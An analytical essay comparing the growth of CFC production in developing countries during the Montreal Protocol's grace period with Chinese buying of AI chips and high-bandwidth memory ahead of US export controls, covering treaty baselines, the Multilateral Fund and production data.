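# Building capacity before limits take effect: CFC production in the 1990s and the stockpiling of AI chips

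## What grace periods, CFC limits and chip export controls are

A grace period is the time between the announcement of a limit and the date it takes effect for a given party. Governments allow one so that factories can convert and officials can work out the details. But anyone can also use that time to build another plant or stockpile goods while it is still legal.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten years longer than rich ones to comply. Developing countries' reported production of CFCs roughly doubled between 1986 and 1997, before they had to comply. More recently, Chinese companies have bought AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines ahead of successive US export controls.

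### CFCs and how governments count them

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in plastic foam and clean circuit boards. The stability that made CFCs safe to use at home also lets them last long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and eye damage and harms crops.

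*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* aims, in its preamble, to control and eventually eliminate total world emissions of these substances. Its limits apply to each country's production and consumption because nobody can measure the leaks from millions of refrigerators. "Production" is the amount made, minus the amount destroyed by approved methods and the amount entirely used up as an ingredient in other chemicals. "Consumption" is production plus imports minus exports, so a country that produces 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. Because some of the chemicals do more harm than others, governments multiply the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP) relative to CFC-11, a common CFC, and add up the resulting "ODP tonnes".

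Consumption in this sense has little to do with use. If a company makes a tonne of CFC in 1996 and stores it until 2002, the tonne counts towards consumption in 1996, and isn't counted again when a mechanic pumps it into an air conditioner. So a country that stockpiles CFCs early has a higher consumption figure for that year and a supply to use later.

A baseline is the level of production or use, past or future, from which governments measure required cuts. For industrialised countries, the baseline year for the main CFCs is 1986, which had ended before negotiators finished the treaty in September 1987. From 1994, these countries could consume no more than a quarter of what they had consumed in 1986.

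Developing countries got later deadlines and a different baseline. Under Article 5 of the treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms per head of the original group of controlled substances (an "Article 5 country") can delay its cuts by ten years. It measures those cuts from its average for 1995 to 1997, years that were still in the future in 1987, or from 0.3 kilograms per head if that is lower.

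### Accelerators, memory and export licences

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the calculations used to train and run AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many done at once. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which design their chips and have them made largely in Taiwan. The Chinese company Huawei designs a rival line, Ascend, and relies on the chipmaker SMIC to manufacture it in China. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published in December 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the price of a modern AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars and estimated that a leading data centre might hold 100,000 of them.

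High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed beside an accelerator to feed it data fast enough. With ordinary memory, the accelerator would be idle much of the time, so a country that can make the processor but cannot get HBM cannot make a competitive accelerator. CSIS cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. At the end of 2024, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the HBM market. Huawei also depended on these companies, and on Samsung most of all.

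An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of certain goods abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority to impose such controls (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers the rules. It keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies, and another list, called the Entity List, of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers a danger to US security or foreign policy. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the goods, the destination, the buyer and the purpose.

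The rules also apply to companies outside the United States. Since 2020, US controls have covered any firm that uses American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The same legal mechanism covers Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory chips, which the two companies make with American machines.

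For most chip controls a technical threshold decides which products need a licence. The memory control of December 2024, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), is a fairly simple case. An exporter takes the data a memory stack can move in a second, in gigabytes, and divides it by the area of the stack in square millimetres. If the answer is above 2, a sale to China needs a licence. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 300 gigabytes a second scores 3 and falls under the control, as did every HBM stack then in production. The bureau chose a ratio so that chip designers could not get round the limit by fitting a larger number of small stacks. (CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3. In the rule, that figure is the ceiling for a narrow exception, which covers memory on its way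 to certain packaging sites.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews licence applications for the most sensitive goods under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it expects to refuse them. Some lawyers describe this policy as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bureau decides other applications case by case, and it can move a product from one policy to the other without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker accelerators from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions.

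A rule has an effective date, and sometimes a later compliance date for parts of it. The December 2024 rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with its memory provisions until 31 December, a grace period of 29 days. Shipments already on their way to port on 6 January 2025 could still arrive until 3 February. Other rules allow less time, and the grace period can differ between the companies a rule covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its latest chip rule, on remote access to accelerators in foreign data centres, on 15 November 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), and it was in force four days later. But data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's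 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Three reasons for growth before a deadline

A steep rise in production or purchases after a limit is announced could have at least three causes, and they call for different remedies. People may be racing the deadline, but the rise alone is not enough to conclude that they are.

One is ordinary demand. Families with rising incomes buy refrigerators, and companies that want to offer AI services buy accelerators. They would have bought them even if nobody had announced limits.

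Companies can also respond to a coming limit by buying or producing early what it will later forbid. For example, a company that would have bought memory over three years buys it all in one year, even though it must pay for storage and the memory may be out of date before it is needed.

People may also want to raise the figure on which later rights or payments depend. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes a year, and its baseline will be its average production over three future years. If it makes 150 tonnes in each of those years, it may still make 75 tonnes a year, instead of 50, when the treaty requires it to cut production to half its baseline. It gets this higher allowance even if nobody wanted the extra output. Plant owners have the same incentive to expand if they expect to be paid later to close, and paid more for a bigger plant.

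A baseline in the past removes this incentive, since nobody can raise production in a year that is over. The Montreal Protocol used 1986 as the baseline for industrialised countries and limited what they could add to it. A country could add the output of an unfinished CFC plant only if it had begun or contracted for the plant before 16 September 1987, the day the treaty opened for signature, and had provided for it in national legislation before the start of 1987. It also had to finish the plant by the end of 1990. For Article 5 countries, the main protection was a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head. This left the most populous countries a great deal of room, since the ceiling for a country of a billion people was 300,000 tonnes a year.

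The three reasons should produce different patterns. Ordinary demand should not jump or drop at a legal date. Early buying produces a peak before the deadline, a slump after it, and large stocks in between. If people are raising a baseline, growth should be concentrated in the years used to calculate it, with no reason to continue afterward. In practice the patterns overlap, and a single factory owner can have all three motives at once, so a national total seldom shows which motive was responsible. Evidence about stocks, prices or what buyers did with the goods is usually more informative.

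The problem is a little simpler for chips, because US export controls generally don't give Chinese buyers an allowance that grows with their past purchases. The closest thing to a quota is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive for domestic use. Chinese companies cannot raise that limit by buying more. When their purchases jump before a new US rule, the main possible explanations are therefore early buying and ordinary demand, which the AI boom has made very strong.

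### Capacity and stockpiles

People can acquire capacity or a stockpile during a grace period, and the difference matters a good deal. Capacity is plant or equipment that can keep producing, such as a CFC plant or a chip factory. A stockpile is finished goods held for later use, which nobody can replace once they are used up or worn out.

Memory chips provide an example of each. In late July 2024 Reuters reported that the United States would probably restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and by early August, according to CSIS, Chinese companies had begun stockpiling it on a massive scale. Each stack they bought can go into only one accelerator. But CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, had reportedly started buying equipment to make HBM itself that February. If its production line works, it will produce new stacks every year, and CSIS points out that the United States and its allies cannot in practice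 take back machines they have already sold.

A stockpile therefore delays the effect of a limit by a roughly predictable time. For example, two million stacks, used at a million a year, last two years. The delay from added capacity can't be calculated this way. A plant may wear out or stop for lack of foreign spare parts, but its owners may also learn enough from running it to build the next one on their own. Its workers and customers also lose something when it shuts.

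Accelerators don't fit neatly into this division, since each one keeps doing useful calculations for years after it is bought. They still belong with stockpiles, because an accelerator cannot make another accelerator, and a company that buys 100,000 of them has only that many until they begin to fail.

### Agreed limits and imposed ones

Developing countries had a say in the terms of the Montreal Protocol. To tighten the limits, governments try for consensus, and if that fails they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Article 5 countries and a majority of the others. They must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the decision normally takes effect six months after countries receive formal notice, so countries get at least about a year's warning of a new cut.

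The bargain gave Article 5 countries money and a grace period intended to help them. The text published by UNEP makes their compliance depend on financial help and the transfer of technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet its obligations because the help was inadequate, it may notify the other countries, which then suspend the procedure for dealing with violations at least until their next meeting.

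One state imposes an export control on another, and the target has no vote. It usually gets little or no notice. American law allows this because the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual duties to publish a proposal, take public comments and wait before the rule takes effect. The bureau restricts memory and machines to slow China's production of advanced chips, so giving Chinese companies more time to buy them would also work against its purpose.

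Export controls legally bind sellers, and a grace period gives them time to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it staggered the dates in its December 2024 controls so that companies could classify their goods and prepare. Chinese customers get the same extra weeks. Before and after that period, they can also buy from anyone the rule does not reach or try to make the goods in China. CSIS judged that the delay between the first clear signs of American intentions and the date of the rule would significantly weaken the December 2024 controls. In its view, the delay spared American sellers and their Chinese customers some losses but made it easier for China to build its own industry.

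## 1987 to 1991: how developing countries won ten more years and a fund

When negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, most developing countries used very small amounts of CFCs, and hardly any had plants to make them. They expected to use far more as their people bought refrigerators, and their governments saw little reason to give up a cheap chemical because of damage that rich countries had done. The treaty offered them a delay. By the middle of 1990 they had also obtained a fund and a stronger vote, after China and India made clear that they would not join without money.

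### The terms of Article 5

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the treaty as negotiators first agreed it. To get ten extra years, a developing country must be below a limit of 0.3 kilograms per head, which covers both CFCs and halons (related chemicals used to put out fires). It must be below the limit on the day the treaty takes effect for it, or at some later point before 1999, and must not exceed it during the delay.

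India consumed about 10 grams of ozone-depleting substances per head in 1991, a thirtieth of the ceiling, according to India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure* (1997). The article also gave an estimate that unchecked Indian demand might reach 184,200 tonnes by 2010, which would still have been well within the limit for so populous a country.

The delay exists so that a country can meet its "basic domestic needs". In 1989 governments agreed, in UNEP's *Decision I/12C*, that this did not allow a country to expand its production of goods containing the chemicals to supply other countries. An Indian factory could make more refrigerators to sell in India, but could not expand production for export. The decision's wording covers only the goods, not the chemicals themselves. Industrialised countries could exceed their production limits to supply Article 5 countries, at first by 10 per cent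 of their 1986 output and later by 15 per cent. At the later rate, a country that had made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could still make 15,000 tonnes a year for developing countries after it had stopped using CFCs itself.

The timetable became much stricter after 1987. The original treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their CFC consumption in 1989, cut it by a fifth in 1993 and halve it in 1998. With ten years added, developing countries would have reached the last step in 2008 and could have kept using half their baseline indefinitely. In London in June 1990, governments decided to end CFCs altogether, by 2000 in industrialised countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought that date forward to 1996. A 1995 review let developing countries count their ten years from the London dates (UNEP's *Annex I* (1995)), so their final deadline was 2010, fourteen years after that of industrialised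 countries. The dates below come from UNEP's *Annex A*.

| | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per head if lower |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | January 2005 |
| 75% cut | January 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | January 2007 |
| Zero, apart from essential uses | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Under these dates, a country that consumed three extra tonnes during the baseline years could consume about seven extra tonnes later. One extra tonne in each of 1995, 1996 and 1997 raised its average by one tonne. That allowed it an extra tonne a year for five and a half years from July 1999, an extra half tonne in each of 2005 and 2006, and an extra 0.15 tonnes in each of the next three years. Under the 1987 terms, which had no final date, the extra allowance would never have run out.

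### When countries knew which years would count

The September 1987 text already set the 1995–97 period for consumption, more than seven years before that period began. The period for production took much longer to settle.

The 1987 treaty limited both production and consumption, but it gave developing countries a baseline only for consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) still lists only the consumption baseline for them. India's delegate later argued that, on a strict reading, a developing country's production limit would have to equal its past consumption. On that reading, a country that made 100 tonnes a year, exported 30 and imported none would have had a baseline of 70 tonnes, and would have had to cut its output by 30 per cent on the first day of the freeze. A country that imported a lot could have produced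 more than it ever had.

At their 1995 meeting in Vienna, governments recognised that separate production baselines could help secure supplies for developing countries at fair prices and prevent a monopoly (UNEP's *Decision VII/9*), but they did not change the treaty. India explained that they had agreed on the baseline but could not formally adopt it because the rules required six months' notice of such proposals. India proposed its text in February 1997 (UNEP's *Consideration and Consolidation of the Amendments and Adjustments Proposed by Parties*, 1997). When a working group discussed it that June, India said the matter was closed. Another delegate disagreed and asked the group to leave the dates open and include 1996 as a possibility (UNEP's *Report Of The Fifteenth-Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group*, 1997).

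Governments adopted 1995–97 as the production baseline at their meeting of 15 to 17 September 1997, when three and a half months of that period remained. The change took effect in June 1998, after the period had ended (UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997)).

How far ahead a factory owner could plan for 1995–97 depended on where the customers were. CFCs made and sold at home counted towards national consumption, and everyone had known since 1987 that consumption in those years would set the later limits. Exports did not count towards consumption, and exporters had at most two years' notice that their exports would raise a production baseline. They also had to rely on an understanding that was not yet part of the treaty.

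### The trade ban

A country that stayed out of the treaty had no limits on CFCs. To discourage this, Article 4 restricted its trade with countries that had joined.

The restrictions came in stages. From January 1990, members could not import CFCs or halons from outsiders, and from 1993 they could not export them to outsiders. The 1987 text had imposed the export ban only on developing-country members. Industrialised members could have kept exporting if they counted those tonnes as their own consumption. The London meeting extended the ban to all members. Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, had proposed starting the export restrictions in 1991 to push outsiders to join, according to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), but governments kept the later date. Members would also list goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from outsiders. They would then consider restricting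 imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which could include electronics with circuit boards cleaned in CFCs. Outsiders could escape the bans by meeting the treaty's limits and reporting data to prove it.

The ban gave countries with no CFC plants an obvious reason to join, since they would otherwise lose their supply, but it put much less pressure on countries that could make their own. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that the ban could work only if the developing countries that could produce CFCs joined too. Otherwise they could supply the other countries that stayed out, and a second trading bloc might form around them. Mexico was the only developing country with CFC production that signed at the start. China and India did not, which also reduced the pressure on other countries to join.

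### Why China stayed outside

The trade ban seems to have threatened China somewhat more than DeSombre suggests in describing China and India as potentially unaffected. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano used interviews with Chinese officials to reconstruct the argument inside the government, and trade had a large part in it. Imports also made up 40 per cent of China's CFC consumption in 1991, and members would have had to stop selling to it in 1993 if it had stayed out.

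The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the refrigerator makers, wanted China to join the treaty. Its factories could not export CFC refrigerators to members if China stayed out, and it argued that the economy could manage without CFCs if substitutes were available. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that if China had to import the substitutes, its own chemical companies would lose business and some CFC producers might have to close. Most of these producers had only just been set up. The State Planning Commission also opposed joining at first, because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs and feared that the treaty would slow economic growth.

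In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked the environmental agency to coordinate an assessment of the costs and benefits. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help to developing countries. This addressed the objections of both the chemical ministry and the planners, since foreign money could pay for the change.

The new plants probably strengthened China's bargaining position, though nothing in Zhao and Ortolano's account suggests that anyone built them for that purpose. A threat to stay out is more believable when a powerful ministry would prefer to stay out. A country also loses more by closing a plant it has just paid for than by closing one that is thirty years old.

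### What rich countries feared

China and India produced modest amounts of CFCs in the late 1980s, but other governments worried about how much the two countries might make later. India made about 10,000 tons in 1990, according to a newspaper report cited in Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*.

Estimates of how much CFC use could grow in developing countries were alarming. DeSombre cites one from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, that China and India would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Talbot gives two more. World CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined the treaty and used the developing-country exemption, and world use would triple if the developing countries outside the treaty came to consume as much as developed ones. Talbot's figures are better read as upper limits than as forecasts, since they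 assume that very poor countries would use all the CFCs they could. But negotiators couldn't rule that out, because CFCs were cheap and easy to make and the treaty allowed the growth.

New research worsened the outlook. Talbot reports that the air contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine at the time, and that under the 1987 limits it would contain 9 by 2050 even if every country complied. The Antarctic ozone hole would disappear only if the level fell to about 2. That required an end to CFCs everywhere, which industrialised countries could not achieve alone, however much they cut. As their plans became more ambitious, a large country could do more damage to them by staying out of the agreement.

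This is bargaining leverage, the ability to get better terms because refusing a deal would hurt the other side more. Here it came mostly from CFCs that nobody had made yet.

### From Helsinki to London

In the 1987 treaty, members promised only to "facilitate" access to safe substitutes and the provision of aid. The treaty set no amounts and created no institution to pay them. At the first meeting of members, in Helsinki in May 1989, China, which had not joined the treaty, proposed an international fund for protecting the ozone layer. India, whose CFC production was also expected to grow greatly, worked with China to win support for the fund.

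Developing countries argued that developed countries had caused most of the damage and should bear most of the expense, while they themselves had poverty and disease to deal with first. Switching would be expensive. Talbot compares a 1987 price of $0.50 a pound for CFC-11 with a projected $3 for HFC-134a, a substitute refrigerant, and factories would also need new equipment. When a working group met in Nairobi that August, 18 countries attended as outsiders, among them China, India and Brazil. Some delegations at the meeting objected to any talk of "joint responsibility" in economic terms. Several developing countries asked for a trust fund under UNEP, and some wanted a veto over decisions that affected them. Tolba agreed with them at least on the history, saying that their contribution to the problem had been negligible.

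The United States at first opposed a fund because it feared setting a precedent. DeSombre notes that before the London negotiations, the only major CFC-using developing countries in the treaty were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela.

In London in June 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs to developing countries of doing without CFCs. For example, if a company needs new machines to make refrigerators with another coolant, the fund can pay for the machines but not for the whole factory. An Executive Committee of fourteen countries, half of them Article 5 countries, decides what to finance. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the Article 5 members and a majority of the others. The fund was provisional until 1992, when governments made it permanent.

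As a group, developing countries got something close to the veto they had wanted. Under the 1987 rules, tightening the limits required a two-thirds majority of countries that together accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. This favoured the rich countries, which used most of the CFCs. The London meeting replaced this condition with the double majority that still applies.

China ratified the London terms in June 1991. India and Brazil followed in 1992, and almost every developing country eventually joined. China and India lost none of their grace period by waiting, because the ten years ran from fixed dates rather than from the day a country joined.

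### Whether growth or fairness bought the fund

Rich countries may have paid because they feared China's and India's future emissions, or because they accepted that those who had done the damage should pay to repair it. Zhao and Ortolano report both arguments without choosing between them.

The timing suggests that fear of growth in CFC use did more than the argument from fairness to win aid for developing countries. Everyone in Montreal in 1987 knew which countries had released the CFCs, yet the argument from fairness produced only vague promises. Between then and 1990, scientists showed that CFCs had to be eliminated entirely, and China and India stayed out of the protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator in Montreal, later wrote that developing countries needed aid to "forgo significantly expanded use of CFCs", in a passage that Zhao and Ortolano quote. On that description,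 donors were paying developing countries to limit their future use of CFCs.

The American fear of setting a precedent supports the same conclusion. DeSombre, drawing on her 1996 study of the fund with Joanne Kauffman, recounts that negotiators took care to indicate that the fund did not imply money for other environmental problems. A government paying on principle would have found it hard to limit that principle to ozone. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a government can accept that it owes something and still worry about a much larger bill for climate change.

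Zhao and Ortolano's statement that China had considerable bargaining power is also open to question, because it rests on a 1997 interview with an official at China's environmental agency, and officials may overrate their country's influence on a deal that went well. But China said it would join if there was a fund, and it joined within a year of getting one.

Fairness better explains who could use the money. Any Article 5 country could apply, including many with no CFC plants and little prospect of building one, and developing countries got half the seats on the committee. If donors had only wanted to buy off the big producers, they could have offered a smaller deal to China, India and perhaps Brazil. It seems most likely that the threat of growth decided whether there would be a fund, and that ideas of fairness did much to shape it.

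DeSombre accepts that such help can be fair but sees a risk of moral hazard, in which countries put off steps they would otherwise have taken because they can persuade someone else to pay. The fund's design added to this risk. It covered the cost of giving up CFCs, so a country with a large CFC industry could expect more money than a country that had never built one.

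## 1986 to 1998: how far CFC production grew, and why

Developing countries made almost twice as much CFC in 1997 as in 1986, and China and India accounted for more than the whole net increase. Over the same years, industrialised countries cut their output by 95 per cent. Much of the new production replaced imports from plants that were closing in industrialised countries, so efforts to expand before the limits took effect can explain only part of the growth, and perhaps a small part.

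### Who made more and who made less

Governments report their production and trade to the treaty's secretariat every year. The table below gives figures for CFCs in ODP tonnes. Those for 1986 and 1997 come from tables UNEP prepared for a meeting of the treaty's members, and those for 1998 come from UNEP (2000). Venezuela's 1998 figure is the Latin American total minus the figures for the other three producers.

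| | 1986 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11,540 | 50,324 | 55,402 |
| India | 2,202 | 23,658 | 20,013 |
| South Korea | 1,405 | 9,239 | 5,528 |
| Brazil | 10,218 | 9,362 | 7,986 |
| Mexico | 8,609 | 8,431 | 5,252 |
| Venezuela | 4,790 | 5,663 | 3,652 |
| Argentina | 5,574 | 3,200 | 2,954 |
| North Korea | 930 | 203 | 112 |
| South Africa | 10,800 | 0 | 0 |
| All Article 5 countries | 56,068 | 110,080 | 100,899 |
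| Industrialised countries | 1,002,183 | 47,541 | 45,985 |

CFC production in China and India together rose by about 60,000 tonnes between 1986 and 1997, while the total for all Article 5 countries rose by only 54,000. South Korea's output rose more than sixfold from a low base. Brazil and Argentina produced less in 1997 than in 1986.

Mexico's production rose and then fell back, so it also looks flat when only the first and last years are compared. UNEP puts Mexico's average annual production for 1995 to 1997 at 11,042 tonnes, so the country must have made more than 12,000 tonnes a year in 1995 and 1996, over 40 per cent more than in 1986.

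Industrialised countries cut about eighteen tonnes of CFC production for every tonne that developing (Article 5) countries added. World production fell by 85 per cent, and developing countries' share of it rose from 5 to 70 per cent. China's share rose from 1 per cent in 1986 to almost a third in 1997.

Halon production grew even faster. China made 11,200 ODP tonnes in 1986 and 45,196 in 1997, when it accounted for nine-tenths of world production. The treaty counts a tonne of halon-1211, the main halon made in China, as three ODP tonnes, so the 1997 figure represents at most about 15,000 tonnes of chemical. The increase in China's halon production was almost as damaging to the ozone layer as the increase in its CFC production. Industrialised countries cut their halon production from 186,168 ODP tonnes to 909. Growth in developing countries cancelled about a fifth of that cut, compared with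 about 6 per cent for CFCs.

### Why the 1998 report gives a different total

UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (1998) shows much higher growth, with CFC production in Article 5 countries rising from 44,338 tonnes in 1986 to 109,056 in 1996, an increase of 146 per cent rather than 96.

The main difference is in the starting figure. The 1998 report counts only countries that had reported for 1986, 1995 and 1996. Its 1986 total is 11,730 tonnes lower than the later one, which is exactly how much South Africa and North Korea together produced that year. North Korea had not yet submitted any data when the secretariat wrote the report.

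Excluding South Africa matters more than excluding North Korea. UNEP still grouped South Africa with the industrialised countries in its tables for 1996 and moved it to the Article 5 group only in its tables for 1997, by which time it had stopped making CFCs. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how producers behave during a grace period, but including South Africa lowers the Article 5 group's growth rate. Output in the other seven producing countries grew about two-and-a-half-fold, from 44,338 tonnes in 1986 to 109,877 tonnes in 1997. "Roughly doubled" is correct for the Article 5 group as UNEP defined it in 1997, but the seven-country figure is a better measure of growth during the grace period.

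A year after reporting 109,056 tonnes for 1996, the secretariat also revised that figure to 100,403 for the same seven countries, about 8 per cent less. The revision affects whether production appears to have risen in 1997, the last of the three years that would set the baseline. Production in 1997 was almost level with the original 1996 figure but 9 per cent above the revised one.

### Where the extra CFCs went

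The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so extra production must be matched by higher consumption, lower imports or higher exports. In the UNEP tables for 1997, consumption in Article 5 countries rose by only 7 per cent, from 131,023 to 139,908 tonnes. Their imports fell from 79,344 to 66,013 tonnes, and their exports rose from 4,389 to 36,148 tonnes. Article 5 countries accounted for 90 per cent of all reported CFC imports, so most of these exports probably went to other developing countries.

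Developing countries' combined net imports fell from about 75,000 tonnes to 30,000. Their production rose from 43 per cent of their consumption in 1986 to 79 per cent in 1997. About five-sixths of the growth in production replaced supplies from industrialised countries, and one-sixth met higher consumption.

South Africa affects this calculation too, since it had almost stopped using CFCs by 1997. Consumption in the other countries rose by 18 per cent. If South Africa is left out of both years, import replacement is still the largest part of the growth in production, at two-thirds.

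The three countries that grew most got there in different ways:

| CFCs, ODP tonnes, 1986 to 1997 | Rise in production | Rise in own consumption | Lower net imports or higher net exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38,784 | 21,839 | 16,945 |
| India | 21,456 | 4,501 | 16,955 |
| South Korea | 7,834 | 692 | 7,142 |

South Korea used about as much CFC as in 1986 but made at home what it had once imported. China also replaced imports with its own production, but more than half of its new output went to meet its own growing consumption. In the rest of the Article 5 group, consumption fell by about 18,000 tonnes. Indonesia and Iran used several times as much as in 1986, but large falls in South Africa, Algeria, Mexico and Singapore outweighed these increases.

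In 1997, India made three and a half times as much CFC as it used. Singh, writing in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, names the four largest producers as SRF, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Chemplast Sanmar and Navin Fluorine. Together with some smaller companies, they made about 20,000 tonnes a year, sold about 6,700 at home and exported the rest to other developing countries. Mexico's consumption fell by more than half between 1986 and 1997, and its factories also turned to exports to keep running.

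The treaty let industrialised countries keep making CFCs for developing countries, up to 15 per cent of their own 1986 output. This came to about 150,000 tonnes a year, more than all Article 5 countries consumed in 1997, so the treaty did not force developing countries to build up production as rich countries shut their plants. Industrialised countries made less than a third of that amount for all purposes, over 60 per cent of it in Russia and the Netherlands and most of the rest in Italy and Spain. Their companies left a market that they could legally have kept, and companies in developing countries took it. Perhaps it did not pay to keep a plant open only for export, or perhaps Indian and Chinese producers were cheaper.

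The grace period still contributed a great deal to the growth. If every country had faced the same final date, no producer would have had a reason to take over customers who would soon have to stop buying. But the deadlines were fourteen years apart, so for a long period one group of countries was leaving the business while the other could legally expand. Production could move from the first group to the second without anyone trying to exploit the rules.

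### Refrigerators, foam and the targets China missed

China's own demand was growing quickly. Zhao and Ortolano report that the economy grew by 12 per cent under the five-year plan for the early 1990s. Household refrigerators, foams and fire protection, which all used CFCs or halons, were among the fastest-growing industries. Chinese factories could not keep up at first, so imports rose in 1992 and 1993. Domestic production increased in 1994 and 1995. By 1997 imports supplied only 5 per cent of the CFCs that China consumed, and it exported more halons than it imported. Its exports went mainly to South-East Asia and grew after industrialised countries had stopped production.

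This growth went against the Chinese government's stated plans. To get money from the Multilateral Fund, a country had to submit a plan for phasing out the chemicals, and China's plan, which the fund approved in 1993, included voluntary targets for 1996. That year, China's production of all ozone-depleting substances was 94 per cent above the target and its consumption was 65 per cent above.

Zhao and Ortolano blame weak administration. The environmental agency had issued about 30 policies and regulations, mostly as circulars, the lowest rank of Chinese regulation. Most were meant to stop new companies from making or using the chemicals, and they exempted existing ones. They generally had no penalties or means of enforcement. Until 1997 the agency also kept local environmental bureaus out of the work, although those bureaus normally enforced its rules. In a 1995 notice on environmental assessments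 for projects to replace the chemicals, the agency asked the bureaus to speed up the procedure but did not ask them to use it against new projects that would produce or consume CFCs.

Growth in the foam industry, for example, had little to do with strategy. More than 1,000 small manufacturers, many of them owned by townships and villages, got no money from the fund. Many had never heard of it, or of any requirement to use less CFC. Zhao and Ortolano give this as one reason why the industry's consumption kept rising until 1997. Some foam companies had moved to Guangzhou from Hong Kong in the early 1990s, so part of the increase may have been existing business that had moved. Owners who didn't know a limit was coming could not have been expanding to get ahead of it, and the CFC plants that supplied them were filling real orders.

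The missed targets are weaker evidence than they look, however. A government that planned to inflate its output would have been unlikely to promise the reverse, but China's promise was voluntary and came with access to the fund. Missing the targets also carried no penalty in China's later allowances, which were raised by its higher output in 1996.

### Did anyone raise output to lift the baseline?

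The 1995–97 baseline and the hope of being paid to close both gave plant owners a reason to produce more. Direct evidence that they acted for these reasons would be a document saying so, such as a company's board papers or a ministry's instructions. National totals are a poor substitute, but they allow some tests.

In the 1998 figures from UNEP, CFC production in Article 5 countries was already 145 per cent above its 1986 level in 1995 and 146 per cent above it in 1996. Nearly all the growth had happened before the baseline period, 1995 to 1997, began. This rules out a sudden push during those years, but it doesn't rule out that plant owners planned ahead, because a new plant had to be running by the start of the period to count in full towards the baseline.

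India's exports are difficult to explain in this way. Until the end of 1995, no agreement had indicated to its exporters that production for foreign customers would raise any baseline. India averaged about 22,000 tonnes in 1995 and 1996, close to its 1997 level, so most of the plants must already have existed. If the newspaper report that Talbot cites is right, and India made about 10,000 tons in 1990, more than a third of its growth also came before the Multilateral Fund had made any payments. Hope of payment may have encouraged some of the later expansion, but exporters had a simpler reason to expand, since foreign customers were losing their old suppliers.

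If producers had been running plants harder than they needed to, output should have dropped in 1998, when it no longer counted towards their countries' limits. UNEP reports that output that year fell below the 1995 to 1997 average in several countries, by 12 per cent in India, 22 per cent in Brazil, 40 per cent in South Korea and 52 per cent in Mexico.

Some of these falls have other explanations. South Korea was in a deep recession after the Asian financial crisis, and its consumption of CFCs fell by 42 per cent, slightly more than its production. Consumption also fell by more than a quarter in Malaysia and Indonesia, which made no CFCs. Mexico fits the suspicion best, with high output in 1995 and 1996 and less than half as much in 1998. But its production was already falling in 1997, which still counted towards the baseline, and a manufacturer trying to raise its baseline would have waited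 another year to cut output.

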